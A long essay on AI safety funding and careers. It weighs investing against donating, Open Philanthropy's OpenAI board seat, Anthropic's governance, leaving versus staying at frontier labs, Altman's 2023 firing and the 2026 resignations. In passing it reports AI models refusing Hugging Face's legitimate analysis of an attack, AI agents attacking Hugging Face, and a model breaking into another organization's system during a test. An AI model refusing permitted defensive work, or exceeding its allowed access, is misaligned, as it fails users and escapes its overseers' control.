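Only the last is mainly about making AI safe, and it is 9 percent of the total. Job losses are a serious problem, but money for the unemployed won't stop a swarm of AI agents from taking over the internet. The Public Benefit Fund may not do much to change this. Anthropic suggested that the fund could make large donations to traditional nonprofits or give money directly to certain groups of people, and its main example was again AI's effect on jobs.

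Anthropic pays for a lot of safety research by its own staff, which is probably the most useful thing its wealth has bought so far, but that research isn't independent of the company. A donor who gave a million dollars to a university lab in 2021 got less research, but the researchers there didn't have to worry that their results would hurt sales.

### When investing does more good than donating

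Suppose a funder has a dollar for AI safety. She can donate it now, or invest it in an AI company and donate the proceeds later. Let *m* be the value of her investment, in dollars, when she sells it. Let *f* be the fraction of her dollar that the company would not have raised without her. If other investors would have supplied 90 cents of it, *f* is 0.1. Let *g* be the good that a dollar of safety funding does, and *h* the harm that a dollar of extra capital does by helping the company build dangerous AI.

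Donating now does *g* of good. Investing does *m* × *g* of good and *f* × *h* of harm. Investing is better if

*m* × *g* − *f* × *h* > *g*

which is the same as

*h* / *g* < (*m* − 1) / *f*

If *m* is 20 and *f* is 0.1, the right-hand side is 190. Investing is then better unless a dollar of extra capital does more than 190 times as much harm as a dollar spent on safety does good. If the company could not have got the money elsewhere, *f* is 1 and the right-hand side falls to 19.

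| | *f* = 0.1 | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake multiplies 20 times | 190 | 38 | 19 |
| Stake multiplies 4 times | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Stake multiplies 2 times | 10 | 2 | 1 |

Anthropic's valuation rose almost fourfold between February and November 2026, so the middle row is roughly what a late investor could have made, ignoring the new shares the company issued. The bottom row is more realistic for someone choosing among start-ups, because the returns of Anthropic's early investors reflect only a bet that paid off. If an investor has a one in ten chance of making 20 times her money and otherwise loses all of it, her average multiple is 2.

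The value of *f* matters just as much, and it changes as a company grows. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. One more investor makes little difference to a company with that much money, so *f* is close to zero and buying its shares does almost no harm. The first investors may have made much more difference, because a company that can't raise its first $100 million won't go on to raise the rest.

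Early money can also do more harm per dollar. Suppose the first $100 million made all the rest possible, and each later dollar did exactly as much harm as a safety dollar does good. Each early dollar would then have done about 1,400 times as much harm, well above 190, so investing would have been a mistake even if other investors would probably have stepped in.

If Anthropic makes the world safer, *h* is negative, and anyone who expected to make a profit should have invested. So the calculation can't persuade someone who disagrees about whether Anthropic is good for the world, but it can show a funder who thinks the company is slightly harmful that the profits might still outweigh the harm.

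Founders can't use this formula to excuse themselves as easily as funders can, because *f* is usually close to 1 for a founder. Another investor's money could have replaced Tallinn's, but without Amodei and his colleagues, Anthropic would have been a different company and might not have existed.

### Delay, endorsement and changed loyalties

The formula counts a dollar given in 2027 as equal to a dollar given in 2021. The later dollar may do much less good if later research builds on early research, or if dangerous AI arrives before anyone has spent the money. If it does only a third as much good, a stake that grows 20-fold is worth less than seven times the original, and the figure of 190 falls to about 57. Large sums are also hard to spend well quickly. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, told AsiaOne that using charitable money "is hard".

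Money given later could be more useful, however. In 2021 nobody could have paid for tests on the models of 2026, and there were fewer people to hire. But charities can't plan around money that may never come. Several organizations had counted on grants from Bankman-Fried's foundation and lost them when FTX collapsed in 2022.

An investor known for worrying about AI also lends a company her reputation. If her decision persuades other people to invest or work there, the company gains more than her own money, and *f* can be greater than 1. If each of her dollars brings in two more that the company would not otherwise have had, and *m* is 20, the break-even figure is a little over 6.

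Owning part of an AI company may also change what a donor wants to fund. Transformer reports a prediction on the Effective Altruism Forum that donors from the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". It suggests that PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop frontier development, and Yudkowsky's institute are unlikely to get much of Anthropic's money, while organizations that test models or do alignment research could get a lot.

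That is a prediction, and the staff who give may prove it wrong. Such a pattern would also have an innocent explanation, since most people who thought AI development should stop would not have taken jobs at Anthropic. But the reason makes little difference to someone choosing between investing and donating. If she would have funded campaigns for a pause in 2021 but after five years as a shareholder funds only model testing, the money from her investment no longer supports what she cared about. If a quarter of the proceeds goes to work she would have chosen in 2021, the original figure of 190 falls to 40.

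Some groups refuse such money. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives, and that it has turned money down to stay impartial. Outlets that report on these conflicts can have them too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose biggest donors were early investors in Anthropic.

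### Open Philanthropy joins OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is the clearest case of a funder paying for influence, because the funder could not make a profit. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy explained that it would give $30 million over three years and receive no shares. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week, and oversee safety and governance with another board member.

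OpenAI first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy offered to support the whole organization instead, although most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable. The foundation said its case for the grant depended mainly on the partnership with OpenAI.

It wanted to be close to one of the few industry groups that employed top researchers and were openly trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society. It thought such groups would be essential for employing safety researchers, making their field respectable and advising governments. OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. Vicarious, a California start-up, was a possible third, but it never reached the frontier.

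The foundation expected people to ask why this grant was so much larger than its others. Part of its answer was that it cared most about the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. If that happened, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing the risk. Later in 2017, the foundation gave Yudkowsky's institute an eighth as much, also over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

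This was an excellent prediction about OpenAI, since few people in 2017 would have guessed how important the company would become. But a funder can correctly predict which company will matter and still have little influence over it.

Hoffman, who criticized the founding of OpenAI, thought $30 million was suspiciously cheap for Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board, since it was 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) concluded that what Open Philanthropy really gave in exchange for the seat was its endorsement. By funding OpenAI as part of its work on AI safety, Open Philanthropy was telling everyone that OpenAI was good for safety.

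Some of his readers objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and that nobody they knew had started trusting it because of the grant. Hoffman answered that he worried about what newcomers would think a year later. They would see OpenAI on the foundation's list of safety grants and notice that other safety groups, many of which depended on the same foundation, were not criticizing it. They would then assume that everybody approved.

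Another reader correctly pointed out that the billion dollars had only been pledged. By OpenAI's own later account, the nonprofit received about $135 million from all its donors, so Open Philanthropy probably supplied about a fifth of it. That weakens the argument that Open Philanthropy's money was a token. But as Hoffman replied, if the money mattered, Open Philanthropy had substantially expanded an organization that he thought was increasing the risk.

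A critic of the $30 million grant compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract big investors. On those invented figures, $105 million gives OpenAI a 65 percent chance of success, and the grant raises it to 74 percent. If OpenAI could easily have raised the money elsewhere, the grant changed almost nothing. One defender thought that without it OpenAI would have gone to investors and become a business sooner.

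The benefits are even harder to measure. By early 2018 Musk had left, and OpenAI announced a four-member board, which gave Karnofsky a quarter of the votes. During his time there, OpenAI set up a business, took $1 billion from Microsoft and began selling access to GPT-3. He may have made some of these decisions safer. The same defender said Karnofsky had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but admitted it is very hard to show what one board member changed.

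Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to found a competitor, Anthropic, where he now works. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that he was already engaged to her and lived with two OpenAI researchers, one of them her brother Dario, who also advised the foundation. These ties mean that the foundation was relying partly on its friends when it judged that OpenAI's leaders shared its values, but they don't show that Karnofsky gave OpenAI bad advice or that the grant was a favor.

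### Who has a say at Anthropic

Most investors in Anthropic have much less influence than Karnofsky had at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a special share that gives its seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. Ordinary shareholders can be outvoted on everything else. The strategic partners who hold another class of shares generally can't vote, and FTX got no votes for its $500 million.

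Buying shares therefore gives investors little say in how Anthropic behaves, while founding the company gave its founders a lot. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks sound for corporate governance but not designed for AI safety.

Competition still limits what the founders can do. According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Self-improving AI is close to what Amodei now says he fears most. People who control a company can choose what it does, but if they believe it has to keep up to survive, they may have little real choice.

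### Access to models and to governments

Working for a frontier company gives researchers access to models that nobody else has. One reader of *Have we already lost?* (2026), a forum post about the state of the safety field, explained that many of the most worrying behaviors don't appear in small models, so an outsider may have nothing to study. Companies also publish some findings late or never, so an outsider may discover something a company already knew.

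Access to strong models may be the best argument for being inside a company, but it has become a weaker one as others have released strong models that anyone can download. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff wanted to use AI to analyze the records of the attack. henryaj recounts that the leading American models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish the victim of a hack from the hacker, so Hugging Face ran a Chinese model on its own computers instead. Outsiders could also use downloadable models for a lot of safety research, though they can't study a model that a company is still testing.

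Having a successful company also makes it easier to get governments to listen. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who favor AI safety rules. A rival group backed by billionaires planned to spend $125 million that year to elect people who wanted lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic later doubled its contribution to $40 million. Without Anthropic, the safety side would have had much less money, and few nonprofits could have made up the difference.

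But a company also has its own interests. In 2024 Anthropic opposed the first version of a California bill that would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. It objected to letting the state punish a company for inadequate precautions before any harm had happened, arguing that nobody yet knew what the best precautions were. After legislators weakened the bill, Anthropic gave it cautious support, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic may have been right about the precautions, and a safety group with nothing to sell might have argued the same thing, but people would have had less reason to doubt the group's motives.

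That suspicion can harm the whole field. *Have we already lost?* says that some members of the Trump administration treat AI safety as a plot by Anthropic to capture regulators. The charge would be harder to make if the best-known advocates of regulation did not run an AI company.

### The race to the top

Amodei's main reason for building at the frontier has been to start a "race to the top". If customers prefer a safer product and governments hear that strict precautions are practical, other companies will have to adopt them too. Anthropic doesn't need to win or to persuade its rivals that AI is dangerous, as long as they copy its precautions.

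The best evidence for this is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies like Anthropic's. But *Have we already lost?*, whose author helped develop the idea behind these policies, describes the results as disappointing. The rivals' policies were substantially less strict than Anthropic's. Many companies said nothing about withdrawing a dangerous model, and Musk's xAI had plausibly broken its own policy by early 2026. Anthropic then loosened its policy, dropping its promise to stop unilaterally.

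Anthropic's defenders say that critics judge the company against a world in which nobody builds frontier AI. One defender argued in 2026 that it should be judged against one in which only OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the field. He doubted that, without Anthropic, companies would work as closely with the British government's AI safety institute, or that researchers would have done as much to test models and study how they go wrong. Even so, he was uncertain whether Anthropic had done more good than harm.

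That comparison is right for judging the decision to found Anthropic in 2021, when OpenAI and Google were already well ahead, but not for judging the founders' earlier work at OpenAI, which helped create the race they later said they had to join.

### The dispute over scaling

A critical essay from 2025 describes Anthropic's founders as "moderate accelerationists" who repeatedly chose to speed up AI and explained each time why this would make it safer. The essay relies heavily on Hao's history of OpenAI.

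Amodei helped lead the OpenAI teams that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2019 Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand of the best available chips, at a time when people thought a model was large if it needed a few dozen. Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand for GPT-3. Hao reports that many colleagues doubted it would work, and that some suggested growing the models gradually, which would have been more scientific and easier to predict.

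In January 2020 Amodei and his colleagues published OpenAI's findings on scaling as formulas known as scaling laws. Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the paper. The formulas let investors estimate how much better a bigger model would be. henryaj argues that they made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model, and that nobody would have wanted to spend so much without them.

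Amodei's safety argument for going fast was that if OpenAI was far ahead, it could keep a powerful new model private and take its time making it safe. OpenAI's leaders agreed to build GPT-3 quickly, but in June 2020 they began selling access to it, which Amodei had not intended. His plan depended on keeping the model private, and he was not in charge of that decision.

The essay's claim that nobody else was ready to do this is plausible. Google's executives rejected a proposal from Jeff Dean, then its head of AI research, to pool the company's computing power for one giant model. They changed their minds only after ChatGPT came out.

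But the same story also supports Amodei's case. If Google's leaders could see GPT-3 and its published methods for more than two years without rushing to compete, then publishing the work did not start the race by itself. The race started when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after Amodei had left the company. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude that spring and chose to use it for safety research before selling it. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, and the world got perhaps half a year of relative calm.

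The restraint did not last long. In 2023 Anthropic told investors that it planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. In October 2024 it was the first major company to offer a model that could operate a computer by itself.

A reader who disagreed with the essay conceded that GPT-3 had sped AI up without any direct benefit to safety, but he still thought it was better for language models to come early. Computer chips improve every year, so companies that started later would have had much more computing power, and their models would have improved more abruptly. Researchers call this a hardware overhang. The essay's author replied that the boom in language models had led chipmakers to invest more and build more factories, so starting early did more than use chips that would otherwise have sat idle. Both effects are real, and neither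 man claimed to know which was larger.

### The dispute over training on human feedback

Amodei and Paul Christiano, another OpenAI researcher, also helped invent the technique that turned language models into useful assistants. They published it in 2017 as a way to teach an AI system goals that are hard to write down, such as doing a backflip. A person watches two short clips of the system's behavior and chooses the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which behavior people will prefer, and the system practices getting high scores from that model. In early experiments, people had to judge less than 1 percent of what the system did.

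Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Amodei became interested in larger language models partly because he wanted a system people could talk to about their values, which they could not do with a simulated gymnast. The method worked extremely well. A language model that has only learned to predict text tends to continue whatever someone types, but training it on people's preferences makes it try to answer. henryaj says this step was "essential for building the dangerous thing" because it made the models worth paying for.

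Christiano defends the work by arguing that companies would eventually have found out how capable their models were. If nobody had trained the models to be useful, people would have underestimated them for longer, and progress would have been slower at first and then more sudden. The technique also gave researchers a first practical method of making a large model behave as people want, which they could study and try to improve.

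The 2025 essay makes two claims that don't fit together very well. It says that OpenAI might never have reached a product like ChatGPT without Amodei and his colleagues, and that their work did little for safety, because any company would have trained its models to behave acceptably once customers and regulators complained. But both claims are largely about the same training. Amodei and Christiano deserve less credit for making models safer and less blame for making them saleable if others would soon have invented it, and more of both if not.

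The reader who defended Anthropic also thinks people will learn to align AI by working on the models companies are actually building, so some of them have to work at those companies. The essayist disagrees because he thinks this kind of work can't control a system that keeps learning and changing itself. In his view, an alignment researcher gives up almost nothing by staying out of a frontier company.

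### When one company employs most of the field

Anthropic's success has also left a smaller share of AI safety talent outside the company. *Have we already lost?* estimates that in 2024 Anthropic probably employed more of the world's safety talent, weighted by skill, than any other organization. By early 2026 the author thought its share was more than half, though he did not publish a calculation. He didn't think this was necessarily bad, since Anthropic needs those people if the plan is for it to win the race and then slow down. But if Anthropic is wrong about something important, or if money and status distort its judgment, most of the field may make the same mistake.

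His readers disagreed about how serious this was. One called it an exaggeration, because there are plenty of safety organizations besides Anthropic. Another said the claim was false for policy, forecasting and public opinion but quite plausible for technical work.

If he is even roughly right, the argument that staying out means giving up talent has become partly self-fulfilling. An alignment researcher who turns down Anthropic in 2026 gives up more colleagues than she would have in 2021, because so many others have joined. Funders can make independent work more attractive by paying for it, and Anthropic's shareholders will soon have more money for that than anyone else, though at least one independent group, METR, won't take money from the company itself.

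## Leaving an AI company or staying to influence it

An alignment researcher who comes to think her frontier company is reckless can resign or stay and argue. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what customers, employees and citizens do when an organization gets worse.

Employees have more influence over a company's decisions when they might quit over them. Suppose that losing a researcher would cost her company $20 million, and her manager thinks there is a 30 percent chance she will quit if he refuses to order more safety tests. Refusing then costs the company $6 million on average, so he should agree if the tests cost less than that. Once she has quit, the company loses the $20 million whether or not he orders the tests. He may still order them to keep her colleagues from leaving too, but she can no longer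 argue for them in meetings.

A researcher's threat to quit works only if her employer believes it, and the employer is more likely to believe it if she has somewhere to go. A top AI researcher can easily find work at a rival frontier company. But if she wants the whole industry to slow down, moving to a rival may punish her employer without slowing the industry.

Hirschman saw two other problems that apply to AI companies. The people who care most about quality often leave first, and those who remain don't complain much. Also, some organizations do harm that people can't escape by leaving. Someone who works at an AI company will still live in the world its models affect if she leaves, so she may feel that she has to stay to prevent the worst, and feel it more strongly as the company gets worse. Hirschman was thinking partly of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but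 did not resign. Their colleagues let them object and discounted the objections in advance.

### What leaving is supposed to achieve

The simplest argument for leaving is that it takes labor away from dangerous work. This argument holds only if the employee's work adds to the danger, the company can't easily replace her, and she doesn't do the same work elsewhere.

If a company takes three months to replace a researcher and the new person is 90 percent as good, the company loses about five months of her work over two years. If she spends those two years at a rival, the rival gains far more than that. Leaving a company slows the field only if the researcher also leaves the field or moves to less harmful work.

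The employee's job also matters. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. His departure meant less labor went into making models more capable. When an alignment researcher leaves, the company loses some of its ability to make those models safe. An adviser could therefore tell a pretraining researcher to leave and an alignment researcher to stay without contradiction.

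Outsiders can also learn something when an employee leaves, though they may learn little from a single resignation. If a careful company has 1,000 employees, and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of quitting in public protest in a given year, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. So it matters who leaves. When David Robinson left OpenAI in autumn 2026 and wrote about it in The Atlantic, Matias (2026) called him one of the most pragmatic people he knew, and thought people should take notice if someone like that had given up on fixing the problem from inside.

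A resignation is also more convincing if the person gives something up by leaving. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and in his short time at Anthropic he had seen less of the company than many of the people who stayed.

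The last argument is that people who leave can speak freely. Geoffrey Hinton gave this as his reason for leaving Google in 2023. But some of Anthropic's employees have publicly said that AI might kill everyone, so the value of this freedom depends on the employer. Someone who leaves also stops seeing new models, and what she knows about the company may be out of date within months.

### What staying is supposed to achieve

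Many people justify staying by saying that the company would replace them with someone less worried about AI risk. That may be true, but it weakens another common argument for staying, that they can influence decisions. If a company can easily replace a researcher, her manager has little reason to give way when she threatens to quit. Both arguments can hold when a job involves a lot of judgment. Someone who chooses which safety tests to run can make a difference even if the company could easily find someone else with her technical skills.

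Staying also gives people knowledge that outsiders can't get. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. An outsider could have guessed this, but few people would have believed it as readily from an outsider.

Employees have a mixed record of influencing company decisions. In 2018, thousands of Google employees opposed a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, and Google didn't renew it. Palantir took the work instead, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. In 2024, Google fired 50 employees who had protested a contract with the Israeli government. Early in 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 at OpenAI signed a letter against the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Both companies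 later signed classified agreements with the Pentagon for "any lawful use".

Even founders can fail to change a company's course. DeepMind's founders worried about what Google would do with their technology and tried to break away in 2017. Google raised their pay and their staff's, and they stayed. Lovely thinks AI workers can influence which contracts their employers sign, but doesn't expect them to stop their employers from building AI that replaces human workers. Google's employees won on Project Maven by opposing one contract that Google could afford to lose, whereas asking a frontier AI company to stop means asking it to give up its main business.

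### OpenAI's board fires Altman

The strongest attempt to control a frontier company from inside came on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Four of the six directors decided to fire him: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

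Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, so the threat was believable. Sutskever signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the firing. Altman got his job back five days after he was fired.

The employees had several possible motives. Many of them liked Altman, and they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and might have collapsed without him. Whatever their reasons, their threat to leave defeated a board that had the legal power to fire the chief executive.

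Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board, while D'Angelo kept his. Altman also lost his seat but regained it in March 2024. Open Philanthropy had paid $30 million partly for a seat on this board, and the episode suggests that the votes gave less influence than they seemed to.

Accounts differ on how much safety had to do with Altman's removal. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI during the crisis, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024, a law firm hired by the new board attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development. But in May, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Hagey later reported, for example, that Altman told the board an internal safety panel had approved three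 new features for GPT-4, and Toner found that it had approved only one.

In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he had not checked all of it with the people involved.

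The directors probably acted because they didn't trust what Altman told them, including some of what he said about safety. They don't seem to have been trying to stop a particular model. The crisis shows that insiders with formal power may be unable to use it if the staff side with the chief executive, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a board ordered a pause and explained why.

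### The safety staff who left in 2024

Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how to control superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its remaining members elsewhere in the company.

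Leike joined Anthropic that month, so OpenAI lost his labor but alignment research lost little of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, said that by August nearly half of its AGI safety staff had gone. This looks like the process Hirschman described, in which the people who care most leave first. The departures didn't silence the remaining employees for good, since many were publicly asking for a slower pace two years later. Nobody knows how much sooner or more effectively they might have done so if the others had stayed.

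The departures did bring about one clear change. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and had threatened to take away their shares if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. After Vox reported on the agreements in May, Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce them. Kokotajlo kept his shares and later helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might escape human control.

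OpenAI also created a safety committee two weeks after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Altman sat on it at first but left in September 2024, when it became an independent board committee with the power to delay releases. The resignations may have led OpenAI to create the committee sooner, but the company was training a new model and might have wanted one anyway. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days, rather than months, to examine a new model. The people who left had won more freedom to criticize the company, but they don't seem to have made it slower or more careful.

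### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed with him

More people left in early 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, announced on 9 February that he had resigned, warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't say exactly why but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. If it had announced a stricter policy instead, some people would surely have credited his resignation.

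Coxon, who was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September. According to CTech, he had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously, but concluded that nobody could currently trust any company to build AI that did most things better than people. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he also said he was leaving the industry.

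Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate, though he didn't claim it was fake. He also said that researchers who understood the danger carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. In one of his posts, he suggested that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Several of Jacob Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". At OpenAI, the safety researcher Julie Steele agreed that a slowdown was needed.

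paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, thinks these replies explain why Coxon's post reached 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's. A resignation is one person's claim, but Coxon's colleagues had confirmed his. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks events had already made people more afraid of AI, including the attack on Hugging Face. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, adds that most Americans had turned against new data centers by then. He also describes how people may believe a claim mainly because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was right, and someone who resigns with the same message at another time may reach hardly anyone.

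Coxon's leaving and his colleagues' speaking up from inside the company worked together. His departure gave them something to confirm, and they could confirm it convincingly because they still worked there.

### Did Coxon change what the companies did?

Three days after Coxon resigned, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) says he warned that some might not agree. OpenAI declined to comment on the report, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI considering slowing the development of AI* (2026).

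It isn't clear that Coxon caused this. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reports that Altman had already said in July that he supported pacing. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) and The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) also describe other events that could have influenced him.

| When in 2026 | Event | Reported by |
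|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI says the world will at some point need to pace AI | Slashdot |
| Late July | Employees call for a slower pace, and Altman supports the idea | CBS News |
| August | OpenAI pauses much of its model development for two weeks to improve security | Slashdot |
| Early September | Altman and other OpenAI leaders warn that AI is becoming hard to control | Axios |
| 8 September, hours before Coxon's post | Aidan Clark, a research executive at OpenAI, publicly asks whether things are moving too fast | Slashdot |
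| 8 September | Coxon resigns | Axios |
| 9 September | OpenAI says it is pushing for mandatory national safety rules | Slashdot |
| Same week | Anthropic discloses that one of its models broke into another organization's system during a test in January | The News International |
| 11 September | Bloomberg reports Altman's remarks to staff | Slashdot |

OpenAI's policy may also have pushed it towards a pause. The company had pledged to stop development if a model reached a "critical" level of danger before it had adequate controls. Several outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the Hugging Face attack might have crossed that threshold, though OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington a few weeks later, which gave American companies another reason to discuss an agreement.

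Coxon may still have affected when executives spoke and how openly. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post, and British politicians called for a treaty and a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders, however, had already been working on a bill to pause AI. The chief executives' joint endorsement of pacing came four days after the post and probably took longer than that to arrange.

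Better evidence would include:

- **Dated drafts and minutes.** If OpenAI had planned before 8 September to tell its staff it might slow down, Coxon can't be the reason. If the idea first appeared afterwards, in a discussion of how to stop more people leaving, he probably was.
- **A match with the demand.** A company that does exactly what the person who left asked for, when nobody else was asking for it, is more likely to have done it because of her.
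- **A comparison between companies.** If only her former employer changes, her resignation is a more likely cause than something that affected the whole industry.
- **What staff did next.** A rise in resignations, refused job offers or threats to leave would show that ignoring her had become expensive.

OpenAI's 2024 change to its exit agreements does well on these tests. The complaint was specific, the company conceded within days, and Altman publicly linked the change to the complaint. Even in this case, Vox's reporting mattered as well as Kokotajlo's refusal to sign.

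Coxon's case is much weaker evidence that leaving a company influences it. The two companies he had criticized endorsed a slower pace, but companies he had never worked for did so at the same time. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but his plan for pacing did not include the temporary ban Coxon had suggested. paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That seems too strong, since agreement from the head of Anthropic could help others argue for restraint. But nobody has yet shown that Coxon's resignation slowed the training of any model.

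### Bargaining while researchers are hard to replace

Employees who stayed at OpenAI can point to more specific results. Fried and Mills (2026) report in *AI's rebellion phase* that Greg Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticized it. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with legislators. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California.

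OpenAI says its positions mainly reflect what it sees in its own technology. Executives were also responding to public anger about AI, and some had decided to try to influence regulation because they thought it was coming anyway. The donation is better evidence of staff influence than these positions are, because Brockman withheld the money after researchers objected to the group it was meant for. Staff influence has limits, though. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

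The researchers have this influence because very few people can do their jobs. The most sought-after can earn hundreds of millions of dollars, and losing several at once could badly delay a model. One researcher who had recently left a top company told CNN that staff would lose much of this bargaining power as AI learned to do their work. Lovely makes the same argument, though he expects full automation of AI research to take longer than some people in the industry predict.

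If they are right, someone who stays to use her influence later may have little left by then. She would do better to decide now what would make her leave, and to tell her manager while she is still hard to replace. A threat to quit is more effective from a group than from one person. OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated as CEO in 2023 by threatening to leave.

Google DeepMind's British employees have tried something between quitting and speaking up from inside. In May 2026 they became the first staff at a frontier AI company to vote to unionize. They wanted an independent ethics body, a promise not to build technology mainly meant to cause harm, and a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds. If Google refused, they were considering "research strikes", in which staff would keep their jobs but stop doing work likely to substantially improve products such as the Gemini assistant.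 According to Lovely, they planned to avoid detection by continuing with minor updates. That would let them withhold some labor while keeping their access, but Google would have no reason to make concessions unless someone told it about the strike.

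## Whether a pause would lower the risk if the advice were taken

If the resignations and open letters persuaded every frontier company to stop training more capable models for two years, AI might be no safer at the end of the pause. Some researchers think AI would be more dangerous, partly because companies could make up the lost progress very quickly.

### Progress that builds up during a pause

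A pause on training wouldn't stop chipmakers from designing better chips, or AI companies from buying them to serve their customers. Companies could also prepare data for later training. If they used the new chips and data as soon as the pause ended, their models might improve very suddenly. This effect is called a hardware overhang, and some people think a later start on language models would have caused the same one. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* gives the term an older meaning, in which the world already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody works out the software.

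Companies wouldn't necessarily catch up after a pause. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, they would catch up only if the pause ended suddenly or someone evaded it, and if progress could then largely return to where it would have been without one.

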